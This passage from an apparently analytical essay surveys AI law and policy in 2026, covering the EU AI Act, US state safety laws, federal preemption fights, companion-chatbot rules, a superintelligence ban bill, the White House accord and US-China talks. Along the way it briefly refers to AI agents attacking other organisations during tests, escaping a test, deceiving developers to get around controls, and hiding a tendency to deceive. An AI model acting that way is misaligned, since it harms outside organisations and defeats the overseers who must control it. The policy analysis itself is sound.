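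Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents attacked other organisations during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that come from developing a model. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

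If the exemption covers such tests, the Act will do little about dangers inside AI companies, where the Hugging Face attack began. The case against OpenAI may be easier to make than one about a wholly unreleased system, because some of the agents in that attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### Safety laws in US states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

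SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, since the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published plan. But the company writes the plan and can later weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only under another provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

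New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, though fines for several violations could add up. Bad publicity or a lawsuit may deter the largest companies more than these fines do.

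Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own safety plan, which a regulator reading only the company's reports might miss. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within a year, possibly before the first audits.

### Attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws. The order and the policy statement are not statutes, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's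 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has stopped or weakened state AI legislation without any court ruling. A Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there, calling it "unfixable". Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one that mostly requires giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

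Congress could override the states with its own law. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

After the November elections, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

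The technology trade group CCIA wants one national AI standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity. The group's complaint about inconsistent rules is more convincing, because a small company may struggle to follow dozens of different laws.

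According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia suggests dividing regulation by type of fear. The federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states would handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This seems sensible as long as Congress passes its own rules. If it only blocked state laws, the main US rules on loss of control would disappear.

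### Rules for AI companions

Lawmakers have responded to the fear of alienation with rules about how chatbots behave. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

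China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. Regulators' December 2025 draft prohibited services designed to replace social interaction or cause addiction. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. It also let regulators suspend services that refused to comply. The rules affected companies' plans even before they took effect. Shortly beforehand, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents.

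It is less clear whether such rules reduce loneliness. Participants in the trials by Fang, Kirk and their colleagues knew they were talking to AI, and many became attached anyway, so reminders may have little effect. Neither law requires a company to show that its companion has lasting benefits for users, as a drug company must show that a medicine works. Such a requirement would be much stronger and would need trials longer than a month.

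### Fears with no binding rule

None of the six laws limits how many workers a company can replace with AI or requires the company to compensate them. From December 2027 the EU will regulate AI systems that help employers choose, promote or dismiss workers, but those rules address unfair decisions, so an employer could follow them and still cut half its staff. New York asks employers who report mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, which doesn't protect jobs but may give researchers better data.

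Existing laws neglect concentrated power almost as much. The EU bans social scoring, in which an organisation rates people's behaviour and treats them badly as a result. This would restrict one tool an authoritarian government might use, but would not prevent a small group from taking power. Under SB 53, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help make a weapon, commit a serious crime without human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. A model that secretly follows one executive's instructions might do none of these things, because he would control it.

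Constitutions, competition law and courts protect against concentrated power, whether or not someone uses AI. But they rely on officials who are willing to enforce them, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI could remove this safeguard. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to regulate because no single company or official causes it.

Existing laws cover misuse better than any other fear, partly because general criminal law applies to it. Making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer is a crime in the United States, whether or not the offender used AI. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Criminal law works less well against an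 AI agent that attacks without instructions, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the crime.

None of the six laws prohibits building superintelligence. A company could train a system far beyond human ability and still comply with SB 53 if it followed its plan and filed its reports. The European Commission could keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but a company outside the EU could still use it internally.

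Sanders and Casar's bill would be the first US law to ban superintelligence. It would allow prison terms for individuals and the forced dissolution of companies, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass.

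Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is more modest and may have a better chance of passing. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement and have it audited. This would give governments better evidence about whether an intelligence explosion was beginning, though the rules described so far would not stop one.

US export controls already restrict who can develop the most powerful AI by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. These controls could slow Chinese companies considerably, but they don't limit how capable an American company's AI can become.

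### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, including whether they hack other systems.
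- A team inside the company checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

On paper, this goes further than California's law, which requires no outside audit. But the accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, or withdraw from the accord without breaking any law.

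The companies have since accepted some deadlines, which make the promises easier to check. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but they will not know what the auditors find unless the companies publish it.

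Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could therefore make promises the companies have already made legally binding, and the companies would find that awkward to oppose.

An earlier arrangement is also voluntary. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order asks for one month of access, down from 90 days in a draft. A month may be enough to test for known hacking skills, but probably not to find and correct a hidden tendency to deceive.

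### Talks between governments

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Under the announced terms, the two governments committed to talk, but not to limit what they build or to let inspectors into data centres.

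An incident channel could still be valuable. If American agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel would not prevent another escape, and it would work only if the American government knew what had happened and China believed its explanation. Virkkunen's experience suggests that the company responsible might not know what had happened either.

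The European Union hopes that Trump's weaker position after the elections will make a global agreement easier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with Congress but says it will take time. A separate open letter asks EU leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The letter also asks the EU to develop its own ways to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use. A treaty limiting large training runs would depend on the same ability, so the EU could start developing these checks before any other country agrees to a treaty.
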